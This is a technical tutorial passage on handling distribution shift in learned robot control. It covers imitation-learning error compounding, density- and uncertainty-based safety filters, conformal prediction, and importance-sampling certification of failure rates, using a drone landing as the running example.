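In the methods so far, someone chooses a target distribution and then checks how well the data cover it. A robot that acts on a learned policy partly creates its own target distribution, because each action determines the next state. If a small error takes it into an unfamiliar state, its next error will probably be larger and take it farther from the data. An engineer can collect data in the states the robot reaches, or keep the robot within the states the data already cover.

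### How small errors compound

Suppose a pilot lands the drone many times along the same narrow path, and the engineer trains a policy to copy the pilot's commands, which is called imitation learning. In the states the pilot visited, the policy gives a wrong command with probability ε. Once a wrong command has moved the drone half a metre sideways, the training data contain no example of what to do, because the pilot was never there.

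In the worst case, every command after the first mistake is also wrong. The probability of a mistake by step t is at most tε, so the expected number of wrong commands in T steps is at most

ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the limit on the expected number of mistakes is about 5 for a 100-step landing and 20 for a 200-step landing, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the limit. If the drone always returned to a familiar state after a mistake, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2. Importance weights cannot make up for states missing from the log.

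Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) that collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's data.
2. Let the policy act, with the expert taking over some of the decisions in early rounds.
3. Ask the expert for the right command in every state visited.
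4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and return to step 2.

The training data now include the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them. If the final policy's error rate is ε in the states it visits, the expected number of wrong commands over a task of T steps is εT, which grows only linearly with T. Ross and colleagues trained policies to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. from images, and these policies did better than those trained with earlier methods on both.

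DAgger has drawbacks that matter more for a drone than for a game. The policy's error rate may rise because it has to handle a wider variety of states. The expert also has to give commands for situations that the learned policy reached. The most serious drawback is that the engineer has to fly the drone with a policy she knows is unreliable, and the drone may crash before the policy has learned to recover.

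### Looking further than the next step

To keep a robot within the states its data cover, an engineer might estimate the density of the data and forbid any action that leads to a low-density state. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) explains that checking only the next step is not enough, because a high-density state can still leave the robot no way to avoid low-density ones later. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone that flies straight towards a tree because the next metre is clear, and then cannot turn in time.

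Suppose the drone has two possible actions, and the engineer wants the data density to stay above 0.1. Action 1 has a density of 0.5, but it leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01. Action 2 has a density of 0.2, and afterwards the drone can stay at 0.2 indefinitely. A one-step rule permits both actions, and would choose action 1 if it selected the higher density.

A Lyapunov density model gives each state s and action a a value based on the whole future:

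G(s, a) = min over future actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t)]

where P is the density of the training data. The maximum picks out the least familiar moment on a path, and the minimum picks the path on which that moment is most familiar. One can calculate G by starting from −log P(s, a) and repeating the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

where s′ is the next state. In the example, G is −log 0.01 = 4.6 for action 1 and −log 0.2 = 1.6 for action 2. The limit is −log 0.1 = 2.3, so only action 2 is allowed. Whenever an action is within the limit, the next state also has an action within the limit, so the robot can keep its density above 0.1 forever. This is the same property that a Lyapunov function gave the region of attraction earlier, with data density in place of energy.

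How much freedom the rule leaves depends on how the engineer collected the data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards if left alone. With data from random commands centred on zero, the system could stay at a high data density only in a very small region. With data from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, it could do so in most of the high-density region.

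The guarantee assumes deterministic motion and an exact G. In practice, Kang, Gradu and colleagues learn both the density and G with neural networks from the same log, so G can be wrong in unfamiliar states. They prove a weaker guarantee that depends on the size of the learning errors. In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control, the method did better than one-step density limits. But the hopping robot fell over when the minimum density was too low and stood still when it was too high.

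### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Many newer robots act on camera images, for which density is hard to estimate. They can use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change those numbers. A safety filter can then use these predictions to check each action and replace dangerous ones with a fallback action.

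The filter fails if the model's prediction of the future is wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never included entering a forbidden area. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state resembled the training data, so checking the density of predicted states would not have revealed the error.

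Their method, UNISafe, therefore measures the uncertainty of the transition. It trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state, with each member giving a whole distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy (spread) of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. Randomness that all members expect largely cancels, leaving their disagreement. The safety margin is then

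min{ℓ(z), κ(q − u)}

where ℓ(z) is negative in known failure states, q is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scale factor. A transition that is too uncertain counts as a failure just as a collision does. The filter looks for actions that keep this margin positive into the future, so it tries to turn back before the predictions become unreliable.

In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A filter based on the density of predicted latent states correctly classified only 56% of the unsafe states. UNISafe's result also depended heavily on q. Raising q by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%.

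In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar predictions only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
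| Both, using density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Both, using total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Both, using disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Filtering both kinds of failure worked better than filtering either alone. A filter based on total variance, which also counts ordinary randomness as a warning, had the lowest failure rate, but it made the robot so cautious that it often did not finish. UNISafe had the highest success rate, though one run in five still failed. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter for known failures only.

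UNISafe also has the weakness of ensembles described earlier, since all the members can make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and do not claim that the whole filter guarantees safety.

### When the filter causes the shift

A filter that prevents collisions can cause distribution shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and learn mostly from demonstrations. When the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, the arm may end up in a position the demonstrations don't cover, and the model may be unable to continue the task from there.

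Their filter uses a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive when the robot is clear of obstacles. It makes the smallest change to each action that satisfies

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) increases with h and is zero at h = 0. For a drone that descends at whatever speed it is told to, h could be its height in metres and α(h) could be 2h. At half a metre, the filter would then cut a commanded descent of 1.5 metres per second to 1.

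Huang and colleagues tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm with an obstacle always in its direct path. Each model learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task, whether or not it hit the obstacle. The arm collided in every unfiltered run and in no filtered run.

| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T, sponge into basket | GR00T, close drawer |
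|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | No | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Direct path only | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With the filter, π0.5 almost never completed either task, while GR00T did worse only on the drawer. Varying the demonstrations restored performance without adding more of them. Even with 20 runs, the gains for π0.5 are too large to be chance, but most differences between the two kinds of varied demonstration could be.

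Training on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. On the sponge task, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs without the filter, but in only 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. When it was trained on demonstrations of ways around an obstacle, the rates were 65% and 35%.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training distribution closer to the filtered distribution if the new demonstrations are closer to it than the old ones. They treat the filtered distribution as fixed, but retraining the policy changes which states it visits and when the filter acts, so their experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

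Another approach is to train the policy with the filter switched on. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot learning to navigate by trial and error. The filter checks whether the robot could still stop safely after each action, and the policy learns from the filtered actions. The policy also learns how a change in its command would change the filter's output. When Cinun and Hu replaced this information with a crude approximation, success in a very unfamiliar simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Exposing a policy to its filter may therefore not be enough. This approach requires practice with the filter, whereas Huang and colleagues' method needs only recorded demonstrations.

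### Conformal prediction

The filters above need a threshold for how much error or uncertainty to accept. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from data without assuming a normal distribution or a correct model.

Suppose the engineer tests her force model on nine landings that she did not use for training and records the size of one error from each. These errors, her calibration scores, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, and so on up to 0.9 newtons. If the next landing comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and so no higher than the eighth calibration score. She uses that score as her threshold, so her interval is the predicted force plus or minus 0.8 newtons.

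With N calibration scores and an accepted miss rate of ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The intervals are valid as long as the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally probable. A poor model still gives valid intervals, but they will be wide.

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability, because the new landing comes from a different distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee with importance weights. Imagine knowing all ten input–output pairs, but not which one is the new landing. If nine came from the source and one from the target, the probability that pair i is the target one is proportional to

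p_t(x_i) × (product of p_s(x_j) over the other nine)

Dividing by the product of all ten source densities leaves w(x_i). Each calibration score therefore gets a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all ten weights. The new landing's probability goes to a score of infinity, since its error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. The threshold is the smallest score at which the probabilities, added from the lowest score up, reach 80%.

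| Weight of the new landing | Share of each calibration score | Share at infinity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 10% | 8 |
| 2 | 1/11 | 18% | 9 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 25% | Infinite |

The nine calibration scores each have a weight of 1, so when the new landing has a weight of 3, they account for 75% of the probability. The other 25% is placed at infinity, so no finite threshold reaches 80% and the method cannot certify that landing. This is more useful than a narrow interval around an extrapolated prediction, because the engineer learns that she has too little relevant data. With 99 calibration scores of weight 1, the share at infinity would be about 3%, and the threshold would be finite.

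The method still requires overlap, as *JAWS* (2022) notes. Uneven weights lower the effective sample size, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that the actual coverage then varies more between calibration sets. The guarantee assumes the true weights are known, so it is only approximate when they are estimated.

The 80% coverage is an average over landings, so the intervals could cover every slow landing and miss most fast ones. The method also requires that the target distribution not depend on the calibration data, a condition an engineer violates if she uses her test errors to decide where the drone flies next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a version for such feedback, in which the weights account for how the data influenced that decision.

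UNISafe sets its uncertainty limit q with ordinary conformal prediction, using one score per held-out trajectory because successive steps are not exchangeable. This limits how often the filter raises an alarm on familiar trajectories, but not how many dangerous trajectories it misses, because the calibration set contains no trajectories labelled as unfamiliar.

### A region built from human warnings

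One can instead calibrate on examples of danger to control how often the method misses them. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses the states where the runs stopped to build a region that contains a chosen fraction of the policy's future errors.

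In its simplest form, the method measures the distance from each flagged state to the nearest other flagged state. It then puts a ball around every flagged state, whose radius is the k-th smallest of these distances. With 25 flagged states and an accepted miss rate of 20%, k is 26 × 0.8 rounded up, or 21. On average over possible data sets, the balls contain at least 80% of future error states and, if no distances are tied, at most 88%. With 25 flagged states, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4%.

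An alarm that sounds whenever the robot enters the region therefore misses at most 20% of unsafe runs. If the policy fails in 52% of runs, at most about 10% of all runs become unsafe without an alarm. Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that failed this often. In 50 tests in which an alarm ended the flight, none ended in a collision. To reduce false alarms, they subtract each state's distance to the nearest safe example from its distance to the nearest flagged example.

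Forbidding the robot to enter the region changes its behaviour and therefore its errors, but the guarantee covers only the errors of the original policy. Every collision of the new policy happens outside the forbidden region, where the method did not predict one. In simulation with an accepted miss rate of 10%, forbidding the region reduced collisions only from 52% to 32%, and the remaining collisions were concentrated near the corners of obstacles.

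Feldman and colleagues got a better result by leaving the policy unchanged until its planned path entered the region, then steering the quadcopter towards a recorded safe flight. Collisions fell to 14%. The expected rate would be about 5% if every alarm led to a safe recovery. This 5% is a rule of thumb, because no theorem covers what happens after the robot changes course, but larger tests came close to it. The team also used 100 simulated flights, 52 of them flagged by one of the researchers, to modify a real quadcopter's controller. In 30 flights, the quadcopter avoided the behaviour the researcher had flagged, such as flying under a ladder.

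Feldman and colleagues also show how much coverage a shift in the error states can cost. If the total variation distance between old and new errors is d, coverage is still at least

1 − ε − [N/(N + 1)](2d − d²)

(The paper prints this inequality backwards, but its proof gives a lower limit.) With 25 flagged states and d = 0.1, a guaranteed 90% could fall to 72%. The type of shift also matters. When a quarter of the flagged collisions came from one side of a room, the miss rate stayed close to the intended 5% however often the quadcopter later started on that side, but it rose steeply when none of the flagged collisions came from there.

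### Familiar does not mean safe

Data density measures how often a state appears in the data, not whether it is safe. In the earlier example, a drone half a metre above the ground and descending at 4 metres per second could not stop in time. If the engineer's log contains hundreds of such crashes, that state has a high density, so a density limit would allow it. A Lyapunov density model might allow it too, since a drone lying on the ground can remain in a familiar state forever. A density limit would also forbid some harmless states, such as hovering in open air at a height the log never reached.

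The experiments show that unfamiliarity alone is an imperfect sign of danger. When Feldman and colleagues based their alarm only on distance from safe examples, it raised many false alarms, because new starting positions could be far from any recorded flight. In the block task, a filter that covered only unfamiliar predictions let through more failures than one that also covered known dangers. Kang, Gradu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can be wrong within its training distribution.

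Measuring familiarity can still help when the unfamiliar states are also the risky ones. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, made a simulated racing car's safety filter more cautious when the car's sensor readings looked unfamiliar. They then lowered the friction of the track without giving the filter that information. With a permissive filter, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps. It completed every lap with either the adjustable filter or a permanently cautious one, and was half a second faster on average with the adjustable one.

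The familiarity monitor could not detect friction. Lower friction changes how the car responds to the same recorded input, so no density estimated from those inputs can reveal it. The monitor responded to sharp corners, which were missing from the training tracks and were also where low friction made the filter's predictions wrong. If the slippery surface had been on a familiar bend, the monitor would have made the filter more permissive where it needed to be cautious.

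## Testing a claimed safe region with importance sampling

Suppose the engineer has a candidate safe region, a set of starting heights and speeds from which her simplified model predicts a safe landing. The model leaves out some physics, so the region may include a few states from which the drone would crash. To check, she can draw starting states at random from the region, run a more detailed simulation from each, and count the crashes. If bad states are rare, nearly all the runs will end safely, and she will need a great many runs to estimate the crash rate well.

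### How many safe runs are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula to set an upper limit on p for a trial with no adverse events. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. A limit of 0.001 requires log 0.05/log 0.999, or 2,995, runs without a failure. Because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the limit is about 3/n for any large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. About 3,000 landings without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.1%, and about 300,000 are needed to support a rate below one in 100,000.

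A single crash in 3,000 runs raises the limit to 0.16%. The engineer would then need about 4,740 runs in total, with no further crashes, to bring the limit back to 0.1%. Regions that are safe enough also often fail the test. If the true crash rate is 0.05%, half the maximum she allows, the chance of 3,000 runs without a crash is only 22%.

If there are crashes, she can use binomial tail inversion to find an upper limit on the failure rate. For confidence 1 − β, the limit is the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many crashes or fewer is at least β.

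### Drawing more runs from the dangerous part

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, try to get a tighter limit from the same number of runs by starting more of them where failures are likely. A viable initial set is their term for a safe region of starting states. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a nominal distribution p(x), which describes how often each starting state in the region will occur in use. This is the target distribution.
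2. Search for failures with the simulator, using a GP classifier to pick mostly uncertain states near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and occasionally a random one.
3. Enclose the predicted failures in a flat-sided shape F, and define a focused distribution g(x) that is uniform over F.
4. Draw N new starting states from the mixture q(x) = a g(x) + (1 − a)p(x), where a is the share of focused samples.
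5. Run the simulator from each one. Give a failed run the score Z = p(x)/q(x), its importance weight, and a safe run the score 0.
6. Average the scores and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

The importance sampling identity makes the average score an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under the nominal distribution. The runs in step 5 must be new because the engineer used the earlier ones to choose F.

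Suppose the nominal distribution is uniform, F covers 1% of the region, a tenth of the states in F lead to a crash, and no states outside F do. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. With a = 0.5, just over half the runs start in F. The mixture's density there is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 = 50.5 times the nominal density. In 3,000 runs, the engineer would see about 152 crashes instead of about 3, each with a weight of 1/50.5.

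### Why the mixture is safe to use

If she drew only from F, she would never see a failure outside it. With the mixture, every state in the region keeps at least 1 − a of its nominal density. Since g(x) is never negative,

w(x) = p(x)/[a g(x) + (1 − a)p(x)] ≤ p(x)/[(1 − a)p(x)] = 1/(1 − a)

Therefore, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − a), however badly she chose F. The cap is 2 for a = 0.5 and 10 for a = 0.9.

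This is the defensive mixture mentioned earlier. Hesterberg (1995) proposed it in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* as protection against a poorly chosen proposal. He generally gave the nominal distribution a share between 0.1 and 0.5. The protection can add little error. One of his tests used 40 draws to estimate the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. A proposal centred at 2.326 reduced the mean squared error to 2.7% of its value for direct sampling. Replacing a tenth of its draws with nominal ones raised this to 3.0%, and replacing half raised it to 5.3%.

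### From an estimate to a certificate

An unbiased estimate can still be too low by chance, so the engineer needs an upper limit on the true value. Binomial tail inversion can't provide one because the weighted scores are not just zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality would apply, but it uses only the range of the scores, not how little they vary.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that takes the variance from the sample. For N independent values X_i between 0 and 1, with mean X̄ and sample variance V_X, the following holds with probability at least 1 − β:

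E[X] ≤ X̄ + √(2V_X log(2/β)/N) + 7 log(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

The scores Z lie between 0 and W = 1/(1 − a), so Dietrich and colleagues apply the bound to X = Z/W. This divides the mean by W and the variance by W². Multiplying through by W gives

failure rate ≤ Z̄ + √(2V log(2/β)/N) + 7W log(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z̄ and V are the mean and sample variance of the scores. The theorem as printed has the last term under the square root, but the proof derives the form above. It also agrees with the inequality in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

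The last term makes the limit loose when N is small. If no run fails, the first two terms are zero, and with a = 0.5 and 95% confidence the limit is 17.2/(N − 1). Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 17,200 safe runs, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

The next table uses the region with a true failure rate of 0.1% and a = 0.5. It gives the 95% upper limit when the number of failures equals its expected value.

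| Runs | Plain sampling, binomial limit | Mixture, empirical Bernstein limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.26% | 0.70% |
| 30,000 | 0.136% | 0.164% |
| 150,000 | 0.115% | 0.115% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105% | 0.103% |

With 3,000 runs, the weighted estimate has a standard error about seven times smaller than the plain one, yet its certified limit is almost three times as high. Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the variance. If the engineer knew the true variance, she could use Bennett's inequality, which Maurer and Pontil also give, and her limit would be 0.19%. That loss is relatively small only for large samples, although the textbook calls it relatively small.

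### Two experiments

Dietrich and colleagues first tested a car with adaptive cruise control, which must brake without hitting the car in front. They calculated the candidate region for braking at 8 metres per second squared, then ran the simulator with braking at only 3. The nominal distribution was uniform, and the failures occupied a thin strip near the edge of the region. They estimated the true failure rate at 0.00845 from 100 million plain Monte Carlo samples.

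With the mixture, the gap between the certified limit and the true rate shrank roughly as 1/N. The gap for the binomial limit shrank roughly as 1/√N, with more scatter. Changing *a* made little difference. Dietrich and colleagues explain the faster rate by pointing to the ideal case, in which the proposal matches the failures exactly and the variance is zero. The mixture can't reach this because some of its nominal draws will be safe and score 0.

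The last term of the bound is a better explanation because it shrinks as 1/N regardless of the variance. At this failure rate, with a = 0.5, 95% confidence and a perfect F, that term stays larger than the square-root term up to about 570,000 runs. Beyond that, the limit would approach the true rate only as 1/√N, like the binomial limit.

The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. It had to stay below 1.5 metres for all five seconds and above 0.92 metres from one second onwards. With a = 0.15, β = 10⁻⁶ and a million samples, the certified limit was 0.0138. The binomial limit was 0.0143, and the true rate was about 0.0137.

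The gain was small because a million plain runs would already produce about 13,700 failures, enough to bring the binomial limit within 0.0006 of the true failure rate. The mixture removed most of that gap but lowered the limit by only 3.5%. With either method, an engineer would accept the region if the rate had to be below 2% and reject it if the rate had to be below 1%.

The GP's learned failure set also missed some failures, and Dietrich and colleagues note that an inaccurate F reduces the benefit of a large a. Even a perfect F would give an average limit of about 0.0139 with these settings, so the reported 0.0138 is at the favourable end of what the formula allows. The experiment shows that the certificate can be calculated for a system with 12 variables, but not that it saves many runs when failures are truly rare.

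### Other ways to reach rare failures

Several methods adapt the proposal as they go, and their authors have tested them on much rarer failures.

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as normals with different means. The user draws samples, keeps those closest to failure, and finds the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the kept samples. She then draws from that distribution and repeats the process with a stricter threshold for closeness until the samples reach actual failures. The method needs only the simulator's outputs, but the family has to be flexible enough to cover every kind of failure.

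*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses failures that build up over many time steps. A neural network takes the system's current state and outputs a proposal distribution for the next disturbance, such as a gust. A run's weight has the same form as the trajectory weight for policies, with disturbances in place of actions.

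To train the network, the method keeps a set of runs and uses the current proposal to generate a candidate replacement for each. A candidate with a higher weight than the existing run is always accepted, and one with a lower weight is accepted with a probability equal to its weight divided by the existing run's weight. The weights include a smooth score for closeness to failure, so near misses can guide the search before any run fails. The network then learns to imitate the set. The user has to know the nominal distribution of the disturbances and be able to control them in the simulator, but does not need gradients.

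Delecki and colleagues compared four methods on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 samples each. Their version of the cross-entropy method ignored the current state. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| Method | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
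| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The true rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so a plain trial would see only one to three failures on average. The pendulum could fall left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way and so found about half the failure probability in every trial. The state-dependent proposal found both directions. Its 6% error is too small to measure reliably, because the "true" rate was estimated from about 196 failures and has a standard error of about 7%. Delecki and colleagues do not give a confidence limit for a finite sample, so their estimate cannot certify that a region is safe.

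Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, move from nominal conditions to failures through a chain of intermediate distributions. Let f(x) be a safety score, with failure at or below a threshold h. The k-th distribution has a density proportional to

p(x) exp(−c_k max(f(x) − h, 0))

where c_k starts at zero and increases. Safe states lose more and more of their density, while failures keep theirs. The failure probability is a product of ratios between neighbouring distributions, with a final correction for samples that are still safe. Five ratios of 0.1 would give one in 100,000, and each is much easier to estimate than the product. As with the chain of datasets for estimating density ratios, neighbouring distributions have to overlap. The method uses gradients of f to move the samples and a neural network to reshape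 the distributions so that they overlap more.

Bridge sampling had the lowest relative mean squared error in all six of Sinha and colleagues' tests, which used budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator queries. For a simulated rocket landing with a failure rate of 2.3 in 100,000, its error was 0.010, compared with 1.10 for plain sampling. Two racing programs had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but bridge sampling showed that one failed badly about 2.5 times in 100,000 and the other about once.

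The method needs a known nominal distribution and either gradients from the simulator or a model that approximates them. Its error formula holds only for large samples and only once the moving samples have spread properly over each distribution. In a simple two-dimensional test, plain sampling was more efficient for failure rates above about 0.001. Both of Dietrich and colleagues' systems failed more often than that, but plain sampling might not be more efficient on them.

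### Failures that no sample reaches

The pendulum result could mislead an engineer because its ten wrong answers were close to one another. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen in general. They consider a standard normal variable with failures in both tails and a proposal centred on only one tail.

Suppose failure means x ≥ 3 or x ≤ −2.4, which has a total probability of 0.95%, and the proposal is a normal centred at 3 with variance 1. Only about one draw in 30 million falls below −2.4. The estimate will therefore settle near 0.135%, the probability of the upper tail alone, and its measured variance will not reveal that this is too low by a factor of seven.

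If half the draws came from the nominal distribution instead, about one draw in 244 would fall below −2.4, with a weight of almost 2, and the estimate would soon be right. But the mixture helps less when the overlooked failures are very rare. If failures outside F have a nominal probability of 0.1%, a mixture with a = 0.5 needs about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. That is twice as many as plain sampling needs, because the focused half of the runs doesn't help find these failures. The certificate remains valid because its last term allows for failures the engineer hasn't seen, which is also why that term is so large in small samples.

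Arief and colleagues propose estimating the probability of an enlarged failure set that should contain all the real failures. To build it, they train a classifier on a first batch of runs and lower its threshold so that it labels doubtful states as failures. The set's probability is an upper limit on the true failure rate if the set contains every real failure. They can guarantee that it does only if increasing any input never turns a failure into a success. A drone that can fail by drifting either left or right does not meet that condition. In his slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025), Arief also acknowledges that the enlarged set becomes too loose in high dimensions.

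### When the robot or its use differs

These methods run entirely in a simulator. If the real drone has weaker motors than the simulated one, more simulated runs make the engineer more certain only about the simulated drone. Let d be the probability, under the nominal distribution, that the simulator lands safely and the real drone crashes. The real failure rate can be as high as the certified limit plus d. To show by testing alone that d is below 0.1%, the engineer would need about 3,000 real landings from randomly chosen starting states without a single such disagreement. Unlike importance weights, physical knowledge of where the simulator is inaccurate can reduce that number.

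The certificate also applies only to the nominal distribution. In the cruise control test, the failures lay near the edge of the region. If drivers followed more closely and started from those states ten times as often, the failure rate would rise from 0.8% to about 8%, even though the car and the region were the same. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions can lead to overconfidence.

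Formal proofs have the same limit. Other researchers had proved that a controller would drive a small car up a hill from every position in a given range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues tested the controller with a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the car failed about 1.6 times in 100,000.

If the new use stays inside the tested region, the engineer may not have to repeat the simulations, but starting states outside the region need new runs. Hesterberg points out that one set of weighted samples can serve several target distributions. The engineer replaces p(x) in the weights with the new density p′(x), and if p′(x) is never more than B times p(x), no weight exceeds B/(1 − a). With B = 10 and a = 0.5, the cap is 20, so the last term of the bound is ten times as large as before.
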